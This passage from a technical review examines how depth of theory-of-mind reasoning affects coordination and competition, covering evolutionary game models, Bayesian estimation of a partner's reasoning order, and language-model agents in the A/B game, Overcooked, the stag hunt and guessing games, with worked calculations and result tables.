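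If the players had no favourites and both got 1.25 points whenever they matched, but behaved as before, ToM-1 agents would average 1.25 − 2.25x and ToM-2 agents would always get 1.25, so ToM-1 would die out. This is only a rough guide, because the agents might behave differently under the new payoffs. But it suggests that the survival of ToM-1 depends on the conflict in the battle of the sexes, and that the result may not hold in games where both players want exactly the same thing.

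The decline of ToM-3 and ToM-4 is weaker evidence against depth. All pairs above order one scored about the same, so only small differences separated them from ToM-2. Replicator dynamics leaves out chance, so even a tiny disadvantage eventually eliminates a type. The mixture of ToM-1 and ToM-2 appeared in most of the longer games and is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. However, the simulations do not show that reasoning above order two does much harm.

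Devaine and colleagues also varied how many rounds of each game agents played. When the share of cooperative encounters exceeded a threshold, most of the surviving population was below order four. This threshold was lower for longer games. ToM-0 could survive only when agents played a single round. The researchers then added agents that repeat what has brought them reward, which survived only in games of up to about eight rounds. Agents that always played the random equilibrium strategy never survived.

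They compare their result with human data from Camerer and colleagues, in which about 20% of players were at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. They consider the two patterns consistent because both peak around one and two. The agreement is much looser than that, because level 1 corresponds roughly to ToM-0, which died out in nearly all of the simulations.

### Being right and being smart

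The economist Dale Stahl had earlier found no evolutionary advantage for depth. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991), he considered two-player games with symmetrical roles and a finite number of options. His "dumb" players always choose the same option, and there is one type of dumb player for each option. Players at the first level of smartness know how many dumb players of each type there are and rule out options that could not be a best response. Players at each higher level also know what everyone at the levels below will do.

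In some games, only one option is left after players repeatedly rule out bad choices. Dumb players who always choose that option score as much as the smartest players, and both survive. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". He proves more generally that if the population's overall behaviour settles down, every level keeps a share. Even if it never settles, dumb players cannot disappear for good as long as there is a highest level of smartness. If maintaining each level also takes more off a player's score than maintaining the level below, levels above some point die out.

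Stahl's model and the later simulations use different kinds of simple player, so the survival of dumb types in one does not contradict the extinction of ToM-0 in the other. Stahl's model has one dumb type for every option, so some of them are bound to be right once behaviour settles. ToM-0 is a single learning rule, which a deeper opponent can learn to predict over 512 rounds. Stahl's players cannot do this because they never adapt to an individual opponent.

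One objection is that a player who is right in one game may be wrong in the next. Stahl replies that even simple animals can tell situations apart, so a dumb player could have a fixed choice for each game. But the number of types needed grows quickly. With ten games and two options in each, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible types, and none of them specifies a choice for an eleventh game.

In Mohlin (2009), *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, each player reasons at the same depth in every unfamiliar game. Players follow the cognitive hierarchy, with level 0 choosing at random. When players need to match, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice, as in the stag hunt, and gets the same score. Natural selection therefore removes level 0, while chance determines the mix of higher levels.

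This is the closest of these evolutionary models to pure coordination, and extra depth neither helps nor hurts in it. In games such as hawk-dove, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, several levels survive together. The highest levels take over only in a class of games that Mohlin designed to reward outwitting others.

### Reasoning about when to take

Two other models of how theory of mind evolved use games in which the players' interests conflict. These games test whether players will trust or help each other, rather than whether they can choose compatible actions when both want the same outcome.

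In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts and colleagues used the Centipede Game. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes most of a pot of money, which ends the game, or postpones, which doubles the pot. In the four-step version, the player who takes gets 80% of the pot.

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
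| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, player 2 does better by taking than by postponing. Player 1 can foresee this and should take at step 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 should take at step 2 and player 1 at step 1. Both would get far more if neither ever took. In most experiments, people stop between one third and two thirds of the way through.

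Each simulated player has a belief t about the step at which people start taking, and does k steps of reasoning. Suppose Alice has t = 3 and k = 2. She thinks Bob expects her to take at step 3 and will therefore take at step 2, so she takes at step 1. In this example, each step of reasoning ends the game one step earlier and halves the pot.

Lenaerts and colleagues let 25 such strategies compete in a population of 500 and allowed for errors at each step of reasoning. With the settings that best matched human behaviour, k = 2 was the most common depth and values above 3 were rare, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The surviving players were also too optimistic, expecting others to take later than they actually did. One successful type believed that nobody would ever take, reasoned three steps from there and took about halfway through the game.

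The preference for k = 2 depends heavily on the set-up. It appeared when players brought their move forward only when doing so raised their payoff, and otherwise kept their earlier conclusion. With two other ways of reasoning, the best fit to the human data favoured k = 0 and k = 1. When the pot stayed the same size, k = 0 dominated. The researchers chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit the experiments, so the resemblance to human behaviour is not an independent test.

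They later let biased and unbiased reasoning compete in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025). According to a summary in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), a bias resembling wishful thinking dominated under the conditions that best fit the human data. The players in these models never learn from what their partners do, so an optimistic belief can persist as long as it benefits them.

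### Deciding whom to help

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents defect in this game at every order. Predicting the partner more accurately cannot change that, because defecting is always the best response. To cooperate, an agent has to care about something besides its own payoff.

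*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It adds its own payoff to the other player's payoff multiplied by the probability, in its estimate, that the other player is also a Reciprocator. Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, can give up 1 point so that Alice gains 3. If B is his probability that she is also a Reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3B to him, so he gives when B is above one third.

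Bob starts with a probability of B = 0.5 that Alice is a Reciprocator and divides the rest equally between two other types, one selfish and one always generous. If Alice moves first and keeps her point, B falls below 5% at the 2.5% error rate used in the main simulations, and Bob stops giving. If he had refused to help her earlier, he would learn less from her refusal, because a Reciprocator might also have refused. Bob therefore has to consider what Alice believes about him.

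This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having the players treat everything they both observed as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bob works out what an outsider who had seen the same events would believe, and attributes those beliefs to Alice. The agent has no order k, so the simulations cannot show whether one order does better than another.

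Inferring a partner's motives can support cooperation. In simulations with new payoffs every round, Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. In nine-round games, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also did better under most conditions than well-known fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The cooperative fixed rules broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, because they react only to recent moves. A Reciprocator weighs the whole history, so once it is fairly sure of a partner, it treats a single refusal to cooperate as a probable accident.

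## Estimating how deeply a partner reasons

A player who wants to act one order above her partner has to infer the partner's order from the partner's actions alone. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) treats this as a statistical problem and applies the approach to people playing a stag hunt.

### Inferring depth from a stag hunt

In their version, rabbits replace hares, and the hunters take turns moving around a small maze, so each can see where the other is heading. The orders start at one, and a first-order hunter treats the other as moving at random, so order one is roughly ToM-0.

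Unlike in the one-shot stag hunt, extra orders change the choice here, because a hunter's position carries information. A first-order hunter values the stag only when the other hunter happens to be close to it. A second-order hunter can infer that a partner near the stag will help to catch it. A fourth-order hunter finds the stag worth chasing even when the partner is far away.

To estimate a player's order, Yoshida and colleagues calculated how probable each of the player's moves would be at every order. Better moves are more probable, but none is certain. If all orders are equally likely at the start, the probability of order k is

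P(k | moves) = L(k) / Σ L(j), summed over all the orders considered,

where L(k) is the product of the probabilities that order k gives to the moves so far. If a move is twice as likely at order four as at order one, three such moves make order four eight times as likely. In one simulation the correct order stood out only after about 60 moves, because the early moves led towards both the rabbit and the stag.

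A player can use the same calculation during the game. She picks the most probable order for her partner and acts one order above it. Each player considers orders only up to a limit K, so she never acts above order K + 1.

Six people then played 40 rounds each. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, and the stag, which tried to escape, was worth 20 to each hunter. The partner was one of two computer programs. One went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag, and the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. In the researchers' model, these programs were at orders one and five.

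Yoshida and colleagues compared sixteen models of the human players. In eight, the player reasoned at a fixed order. In the other eight, with K from 1 to 8, the player kept estimating the partner's order and adjusting to it. The adjusting models fitted the data better, and the best fit had K = 5, which allows for partners up to about ToM-4. That is far deeper than the 1.5 steps Camerer and colleagues found in their games. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people have less reason in one-shot games to build an accurate model of the other player.

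The evidence that people adjusted is stronger than the evidence for the number five. No partner was above order five, so nobody had a reason to consider higher orders. In the researchers' simpler simulated hunt, the policies from order four upwards were nearly identical, so high orders are hard to tell apart. The comparison also didn't test whether people may have simply noticed that one program tended to hunt stags and the other rabbits, and adjusted to that without any nested beliefs.

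### Three hypothetical partners

Mu and colleagues built a language-model agent that estimates its partner's order during play. It keeps three hypothetical partners, at ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2, and repeats four steps in every round:

1. It works out what each hypothetical partner would do in the current state.
2. It picks one of the three predictions, favouring hypothetical partners that have been accurate so far.
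3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It observes the real partner's action and penalises every hypothetical partner that predicted something else.

The penalties also apply to predictions the agent did not use, so one move by the partner tests all three predictions. The agent has no fixed order of its own. It acts as a ToM-2 agent if it takes its partner for ToM-1, and as a ToM-3 agent if it takes its partner for ToM-2.

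Mu and colleagues tried two standard algorithms for the expert advice problem of choosing between predictors based on their past accuracy. Follow-the-Leader counts each hypothetical partner's errors and uses the prediction of the one with the fewest. Hedge starts each hypothetical partner at a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by e^(−η) after each error. The learning rate η is 1 in these experiments, so each error cuts the weight to 37% of its previous value. The agent then draws one hypothetical partner at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

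Hedge is closely related to the calculation used by Yoshida and colleagues. Its weights become Bayesian probabilities if the penalties are negative log-likelihoods and η is 1, as de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) note in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*. In the A/B game, Mu and colleagues' agent assigns the same weights as a Bayesian observer who thinks that a partner of a given order does what the model for that order predicts about 73% of the time.

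### A few rounds by hand

Suppose Ann is the adaptive agent, Ben is a ToM-1 agent, and both have just chosen A and scored nothing. If ToM-0 players expect their partner to repeat its last choice, the hypothetical ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners switch to B, while the ToM-1 partner stays with A. Ann uses Follow-the-Leader and settles ties in favour of the lowest order.

| Round | Errors so far (ToM-0, ToM-1, ToM-2) | Prediction Ann uses | Ann | Ben | Points each |
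|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ToM-0: B | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | ToM-1: A | B | A | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 2 | ToM-1: A | B | A | 5 |

Ann loses one round and scores in the other 14, for a total of 70. If Ben were at ToM-0 or ToM-2, her first guess would be right and she would score 75.

With Hedge, Ann starts with a probability of one third for each order. If Ben is ToM-1, two of the three possible draws lead her to expect B from him and collide with him. After one failure, her probabilities for ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 are 21%, 58% and 21%, and after two they are 11%, 79% and 11%. She fails about once on average before she coordinates with a ToM-1 partner, and her average score is 69.9 points. With a ToM-0 or ToM-2 partner, only one of the three draws leads to a failure at first, and her average score is 73.1.

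### Results with fixed-order partners

The experiments used the same five tasks as the fixed-order tests. The table shows the averages with the adaptive agent as player 1. More points and fewer steps are better.

| Algorithm | Partner | A/B game, last choice (points) | A/B game, counts (points) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader | ToM-0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
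| Follow-the-Leader | ToM-1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 52.2 |
| Follow-the-Leader | ToM-2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 45.3 |
| Follow-the-Leader | Adaptive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Hedge | ToM-0 | 72.8 | 72.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 47.5 |
| Hedge | ToM-1 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 57.6 |
| Hedge | ToM-2 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 46.0 |
| Hedge | Adaptive | 68.2 | 64.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

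With partners of fixed order, the adaptive agent did almost as well as an agent whose order was aligned with the partner's from the start. The results of the last-choice game agree closely with the hand calculation for both algorithms.

These results also suggest that a ToM-3 agent can coordinate with a ToM-0 partner, which the fixed-order experiments left open. At the start, Hedge draws the hypothetical ToM-2 partner a third of the time, and in those cases it acts at order three. If acting at order three failed with a ToM-0 partner, the average would be about 70, but Mu and colleagues measured 72.8 in one seating and 73.3 in the other. This fits the odd-even rule and counts against the idea that the orders must differ by exactly one.

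In Overcooked, neither cook's moves affected the other's for the first four steps, so the agent had no evidence of how deeply its partner reasoned. The weights changed only at step five, when both cooks headed for the pot. After that, the agent gave way to a ToM-0 partner but prepared to put in its ingredient when the partner was ToM-1. Devaine and colleagues explain that if one agent's actions cannot influence the other's situation, its beliefs are irrelevant to the other, so an agent can detect its partner's depth of reasoning only when the two affect each other.

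The method also depends on the language model. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the adaptive agent averaged 98.9 in Overcooked, compared with 94.7 for the plain model.

### Two adaptive agents

The adaptive agent assumes that its partner has a fixed order. This assumption may suit language-model partners, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that such agents keep the same reasoning level throughout a repeated game, whereas people revise theirs. But the assumption is false when the partner also adapts.

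If Ann and Ben both use Follow-the-Leader and have just both chosen A, they have the same record and make the same choice in every round.

| Round | Errors so far (ToM-0, ToM-1, ToM-2) | Prediction both use | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ToM-0: B | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | ToM-1: A | B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | ToM-0: A | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2 | ToM-1: B | A |

After round four the errors are equal and the cycle repeats. As soon as the evidence favours one order, both agents respond in a way that makes that order's prediction wrong. They score nothing in 15 rounds, as in the experiment.

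Two Hedge agents also have identical weights after every failure, but each draws a hypothetical partner separately. In round one each agent stays with A with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3, so their choices differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Once the choices differ, all three hypothetical partners predict that those choices will be repeated, so it no longer matters which partner an agent draws, and the pair keeps scoring. By this calculation two Hedge agents average 68.6 points, close to the 68.2 that Mu and colleagues measured.

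Mu and colleagues attribute the result to Hedge's greater exploration, which lets it align more easily with a partner whose order is changing. In the A/B game the explanation can be simpler. The agents' estimates are the same until the first success, so only the random draw can separate the agents. Players who toss a coin after each failed round, with no model of the partner, average about 70 points, slightly more than the Hedge pair.

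Randomness also made a large difference on the two grids, but hardly any in Overcooked, where two Follow-the-Leader agents took 51.2 steps and two Hedge agents took 50.5. Overcooked has more actions to choose from and the language model plays it less consistently, so two agents are probably less likely to keep copying each other.

Players who estimate their partner's order coordinate more easily in the stag hunt than in the A/B game. Yoshida and colleagues simulated two such players, with limits of K = 4 and K = 3, who were hunting the stag together after about 20 moves. All the higher orders favour the stag, so a player who misjudges a deep partner by one order still makes the right choice, whereas the same mistake in the A/B game leads to the wrong one.

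### Partners built in other ways

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with two Overcooked players that do not use language models. One was a greedy planner, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning in a population of agents, a method called population-based training. The table shows the average weights the adaptive agent gave each order.

| Algorithm and partner | ToM-0 | ToM-1 | ToM-2 |
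|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader, planner | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Follow-the-Leader, trained agent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Hedge, planner | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Hedge, trained agent | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The adaptive agent usually classified both partners as ToM-0 and occasionally as ToM-2. Mu and colleagues concede that agents of these two orders sometimes act identically, and they conclude that, based on the adaptive agent's estimates, neither partner has genuine theory of mind.

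The weights are weak evidence of how deeply a partner reasons. They only rank three hypothetical partners, and the most accurate one gets the highest weight even if its predictions are often wrong. A partner that followed an entirely different rule would still be labeled as one of the three.

When different types of agents worked together, the adaptive agents needed 48.1 steps on average with Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 with Hedge, while agents of fixed order needed between 56.0 and 64.6. Estimating the partner's order therefore clearly worked better than assuming one. But the agent from population-based training did about as well, at 49.1 steps, without explicitly estimating anyone's order.

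### When different orders predict the same behaviour

After 15 rounds with a ToM-0 partner in the A/B game, the hypothetical ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners have the same number of errors. More rounds would not help the agent tell them apart, because the two orders always act alike under the last-move rule. The agent can learn at most whether its partner's order is odd or even.

Even that depends on the base level, because the rule from the corridor swaps the odd and even labels.

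This does Ann no harm within the game, since she needs to predict Ben's next choice and both labels predict the same one. It can harm her if she uses the estimate in another game where ToM-0 and ToM-2 act differently. It is also a problem for a researcher who wants to know how Ben thinks.

Yoshida and colleagues describe a more radical version of the problem, in which two hunters with no theory of mind, who value states that are good for the other hunter, can end up behaving exactly like two selfish hunters who reason deeply. The difference shows only before behaviour settles down, when hunters who estimate their partner's order adjust to it and the altruistic hunters keep the same strategy whatever their partner does. The researchers therefore included players of fixed order in their comparison.

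Another way to get more information is to ask people what they expect others to do. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* gives the example of two people who both plan to defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One is level 1 because she thinks others pick their strategies at random, and the other is level 2 because she thinks others will always defect. In the experiment, 394 students chose among ten strategies and estimated how often others would choose each one. In the first of 25 games, 14.7% fitted only level 1, 20.1% fitted only level 2, and 34.5% fitted both, even though the researchers had set the tolerance for error at the value that gave the most people a single level. In the last game, 25.6% still fitted both.

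Researchers can also choose a game in which the levels act differently. In addition to their ring game, Zhang and Sarkar built three games of this kind, with a distinct action for every level up to ten. They showed four language models 30 past actions by an opponent, with some random variation, and counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's level. With the least variation, accuracy was 80–91% in one game, 55–66% in the ring game, 10–18% in an auction, and below 3% in a bargaining game. Most of the wrong answers in the auction were off by one level. Distinct actions make it possible to identify a level, but an agent still has to identify it and respond correctly.

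Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge used Bayesian model selection, as Yoshida and colleagues had, to estimate people's orders of theory of mind in the Mod game, which is like rock-paper-scissors with more options. They chose a competitive game because earlier research suggested that competition encourages people to use theory of mind.

### What the regret bounds promise

Mu and colleagues chose Follow-the-Leader and Hedge partly because both have mathematical guarantees about regret. Regret here is the number of prediction errors the agent makes minus the number made by the best single hypothetical partner.

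For Hedge with N hypothetical partners and T rounds, de Rooij and colleagues give the bound

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With three hypothetical partners, η = 1 and 15 rounds, the bound is 1.10 + 1.88, or about 3 errors. Mu and colleagues cite a bound that grows only with the square root of T, but it requires a smaller learning rate for longer games. Over 100 rounds, the bound is 13.6 errors with η = 1 and 7.4 with the best choice of η.

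Follow-the-Leader does very well if errors occur independently and with fixed probabilities, because the most accurate predictor soon takes the lead and keeps it. If the errors alternate, its regret can reach about T/2 over T rounds. The two Follow-the-Leader agents in the A/B game produce such alternating errors for each other. Each agent is wrong in all 15 rounds, while the hypothetical ToM-1 partner is wrong in only seven.

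A regret bound limits how much worse the agent does than its best hypothetical partner, which may itself do poorly. If that partner is wrong in 7 of 15 rounds, an agent with a regret of 3 is wrong in 10. In the A/B game, the agent would then score 25 points, fewer than the 37.5 it could expect from tossing a coin each round.

Even predicting a partner without error does not guarantee the best score. In the stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 points to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, suppose Ben hunts whatever Ann hunted in the previous round, and both have just hunted hare. Ann predicts that Ben will hunt hare, hunts hare herself, and is right in all 15 rounds. She scores 45, the most she could have scored against the choices Ben made. But if she had hunted stag throughout, Ben would have joined her from round two, and she would have scored 14 × 4 = 56.

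Ordinary regret misses these 11 points because it holds Ben's choices fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that ordinary regret compares the player's score with one from an impossible situation, in which the player acts differently but the other side still reacts to what the player really did. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the player's score with what the player would have earned if the other side had reacted to the alternative. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret for opponents that respond to a player's recent policies.

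If both players learn slowly, the two measures largely agree. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that when both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, such as Hedge with a suitably small learning rate, their policy regret is also low. A few rounds of hunting stag would barely change how such a partner plays, so Ann would lose little by not trying.

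This still does not lead the players to a good outcome. When both have low ordinary regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where neither could gain by committing to one action while the other carried on as before. Always hunting hare meets this condition, and so does tossing a coin in every round of the A/B game.

To find out how a partner would react, an agent has to repeat a choice long enough to see the reaction. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that an agent can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds by repeating each choice for a batch of rounds, provided that the partner remembers only a limited number of past moves. In the example, two rounds of hunting stag would show Ann that Ben follows. No algorithm can guarantee this against a partner with unlimited memory, who might punish Ann's first choice for the rest of the game.

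## Errors when language models predict a partner's reasoning

The adaptive agent works well only if its hypothetical partners behave like real ones. If its simulated ToM-1 partner chooses differently from a real ToM-1 partner, the agent penalises the correct order and favours another. The hand calculations for Ann and Ben assumed that players reason correctly at every step. A language model can get any step wrong, which is another possible reason why deeper agents sometimes do worse.

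### One call to the model for each order

Mu and colleagues build their agents from four parts. The first describes the state of the game in words, the second predicts the partner's action, the third chooses an action and the fourth turns the answer into a legal move. To act at order two in the A/B game, Ann uses the model three times:

1. The model gets a description of Ann's situation, with no prediction about Ben, and returns her order-zero choice.
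2. It gets Ben's situation and Ann's predicted choice, and returns Ben's response.
3. It gets Ann's situation and Ben's predicted choice, and returns her response.

In each call, the model is asked for a good move, given at most one predicted action. Feeding each answer into the next call creates the nesting, so the model never has to process a nested sentence such as "he thinks that I think".

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, use the same recursion in games with several players. They start a new session for every prediction and give the model the public record of the player it is simulating. The number of model calls grows quickly with the number of players. In a five-player game, an agent at order two makes 21 calls: one for its own choice, four for its opponents' choices and 16 for what each opponent expects from the other four players. Storing and reusing the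 answers would reduce this to 10.

### From one wrong answer to a wrong choice

Suppose Ann and Ben both chose A in the last round and Ben is at order one, so he will stay with A. At order two, Ann should work out that she would switch to B at order zero, that Ben would therefore stay with A, and that she should choose B. But suppose the first call wrongly returns A for Ann's order-zero choice. The second call then returns B for Ben, and the third returns A for Ann. These two answers follow correctly from the first, but Ann and Ben both choose A and collide.

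With only two options, a second mistake can cancel the first. If each call goes wrong independently with probability ε, the probability that Ann makes the choice that belongs to order k is

½ · (1 + (1 − 2ε)^(k+1)).

If each reasoning step independently has an error probability of ε = 0.1 and there are two options, the result is correct 90% of the time at order zero, 82% at order one and 76% at order two. With many options, mistakes rarely cancel, so accuracy at order two is closer to 0.9³, or 73%.

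A wrong prediction does no harm if the response it leads to still works. In the three-option version of the game, Ann may expect Ben to choose B when he is about to choose A, but she still scores if she responds with C. Her simulation of Ben also only has to match how he actually reasons, mistakes included. If Ben runs on the same model as Ann, as the partners did in Mu and colleagues' fixed-order tests, her simulation will share any mistake that the model makes consistently. She would not have this advantage with a human partner or one that runs on another model.

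Mu and colleagues did not add a check on the model's answers because they considered current models reliable enough for most planning tasks and wanted to keep the system fast and simple. In the last-choice A/B game, their ToM-2 agents lost no rounds in 60 games with ToM-1 partners, so a check would have made no difference there.

In the A/B game, one mistake has the same effect as changing the agent's order by one. A ToM-2 agent that makes one mistake after a failed round chooses what a ToM-1 agent would choose. It then fails with a ToM-1 partner and succeeds with a ToM-0 partner, the reverse of the results expected from a ToM-2 agent. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent reasoned badly or reasoned correctly at an order that did not suit its partner.

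### Belief questions in a team game

Mu and colleagues cite work by three groups to support the observation that higher orders of theory of mind do not always improve performance. In the earliest, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three language-model agents searched five rooms for bombs. To defuse a bomb, the team had to apply coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each agent carried only two of the three colours. Agents could see only their own room but could message the whole team.

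After every action, the researchers asked the agent about its teammates. A first-order question was whether a teammate knew what the agent had just found, and a second-order question was whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it. Human annotators marked the answers.

| Type of question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the agent's own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
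| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

ChatGPT did much worse at the higher order, but GPT-4 without notes did not. ChatGPT's 11.6% is far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It may have consistently favoured the wrong answer, or the annotators may have marked it down for its explanations.

The belief notes were a short text where the agent recorded what it knew about the task, such as the contents of each room, and updated it as it learned more. Although the notes did not describe what teammates believed, accuracy rose by 20 points on first-order questions and by 5 on second-order questions. The average number of rounds the team needed to finish also fell from 28.3 to 12.3. Without the notes, the agents could look back only two rounds, so many of their wrong answers about teammates probably arose because they had forgotten facts about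 the task.

In one error, Alpha, a GPT-4 agent with notes, told the team it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach from where it was. When the researchers asked whether Charlie knew that Alpha knew what was in the room, Alpha answered that Charlie might expect it to find out eventually. Alpha had never reached the room, so it did not know what was there. It missed this fact about its own situation, which made its answer about Charlie wrong.

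Li and colleagues ran each condition three times, with models that are now long out of date. They also did not assign agents different orders of theory of mind, so their results show that early models did poorly on some nested questions, but not that deeper reasoning made a team perform worse.

### A project manager at order one or two

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) varied the order of theory of mind in *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*. A project manager led four engineers through five rounds of work on programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The manager predicted what each engineer would do and then gave instructions. At k = 1, it reasoned about the engineers at first order. At k = 2, it also considered what they believed about others.

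The researchers tested five language models and scored each manager by the share of engineers whose actions it predicted correctly. They reported scores for the first and last rounds, which gives 20 comparisons between the two orders.

| | k = 1 higher | k = 2 higher | Tied | Average lead of k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Round 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 points |

The first-order manager was ahead in 14 of the 20 comparisons and the second-order manager in four. The comparisons are not independent, because the two rounds come from the same five-round process and each model appears in four comparisons. The two largest gaps, 12.5 and 13 points, came from GPT-3.5-Turbo in the first round.

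The score measures how accurately the manager predicts the four engineers, not whether their code works. The program could work or fail regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the second-order manager may have overthought, expecting conflicts and becoming too cautious. But their score does not measure caution, and a cautious manager could still predict its engineers well. Two other explanations fit the results at least as well. The first is that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest model, was bad at the extra reasoning step. The second is that the second-order manager credited the engineers with reasoning they did not do. Only the manager had theory of mind in this set-up, so if the engineers just did their own part of the work, the first-order manager modeled them correctly.

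Their remedy was to change the agents' partners instead of their order of theory of mind. Agents form groups with those whose actions they predict well, and can ask for a new match when their prediction error exceeds a set tolerance, whatever the cause of the error.

### A third level in competitive games

Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning depth of both sides, but in competitive games. In one version of the guessing game, five players chose numbers from 1 to 100, and the target was 0.8 of the average. One GPT-4 player faced four opponents who all used another method. A level-one player in this paper models nobody, so levels one, two and three correspond to ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2. The table shows the share of rounds the GPT-4 player won.

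| | Player at level two | Player at level three |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents at level one** | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| **Opponents at level two** | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a player's advantage depends on its depth of reasoning relative to its opponent's. Reasoning one level deeper gives an advantage, but two levels deeper may give a smaller one because the player anticipates too much.

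Level-two players' first choices averaged 38.4, and level-three players' averaged 32.8. The paper gives level-one players a depth of 0.25, which corresponds to a choice of about 47. Against four opponents at 47, the best choice is about 36. The level-two average is 2.4 too high, and the level-three average is slightly further off, at 3.2 too low. Both are still much closer to 36 than the opponents' 47 is, which may be why the third level reduced performance so little.

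However, this evidence is weak. Each figure comes from ten games of ten rounds, so the differences are 5 and 8 rounds out of 100. Even if the rounds were independent, each difference would be only about one standard error.

In the other game, players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought. Against level-one opponents, the player already lasted 9.4 days on average, and a third level of reasoning made no difference. Against level-two opponents, the third level raised the average from 6.8 days to 8.3.

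In these games, the player who reasons more deeply gains at the others' expense, so each player benefits from reasoning one level above the rest. In the A/B game, both players get the same points, and a player does just as well reasoning one order below its partner as one order above.

Zhang and colleagues also found that predicting opponents in separate calls worked better than predicting them and choosing a move in one. GPT-4, prompted to do both in a single answer, won 40% of rounds in the guessing game across seven kinds of opponent. The level-two player, which simulated its opponents separately, won 65%, and its predictions were more accurate from the first round on.

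### How to tell the explanations apart

A drop in performance at a higher order of theory of mind has three competing explanations. The first is weak nested prediction, where the agent makes mistakes when it simulates its partner. The second is over-reasoning, where further thinking makes the agent act worse, for instance by making it hesitate, even if its predictions are right. The third is mismatched orders, where the agent correctly simulates the partner it assumes it has, but the real partner reasons at a different order.

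Researchers use "overthinking" inconsistently. Shao and colleagues use it to mean excessive caution, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean a mismatch in which a player is two levels above its opponent.

| Explanation | What the drop should depend on | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak nested prediction | How capable the model is | Replacing the simulated partner with an exact calculation |
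| Over-reasoning | The agent's own order | Lowering the agent's order, whoever the partner is |
| Mismatched orders | The combination of the two orders | Changing the order of either agent |

A good test would vary both agents' orders, record every simulated choice, and then compare the agent's final prediction with what a correct ToM-(k − 1) agent would do in the same state and with what the partner did. If the prediction differs from the correct agent's choice, the simulation was faulty. If it matches that choice but not the partner's, the orders were mismatched. If it matches both and the agent still acts badly, over-reasoning is the likely explanation, although the agent may instead have made an ordinary mistake in its last step.

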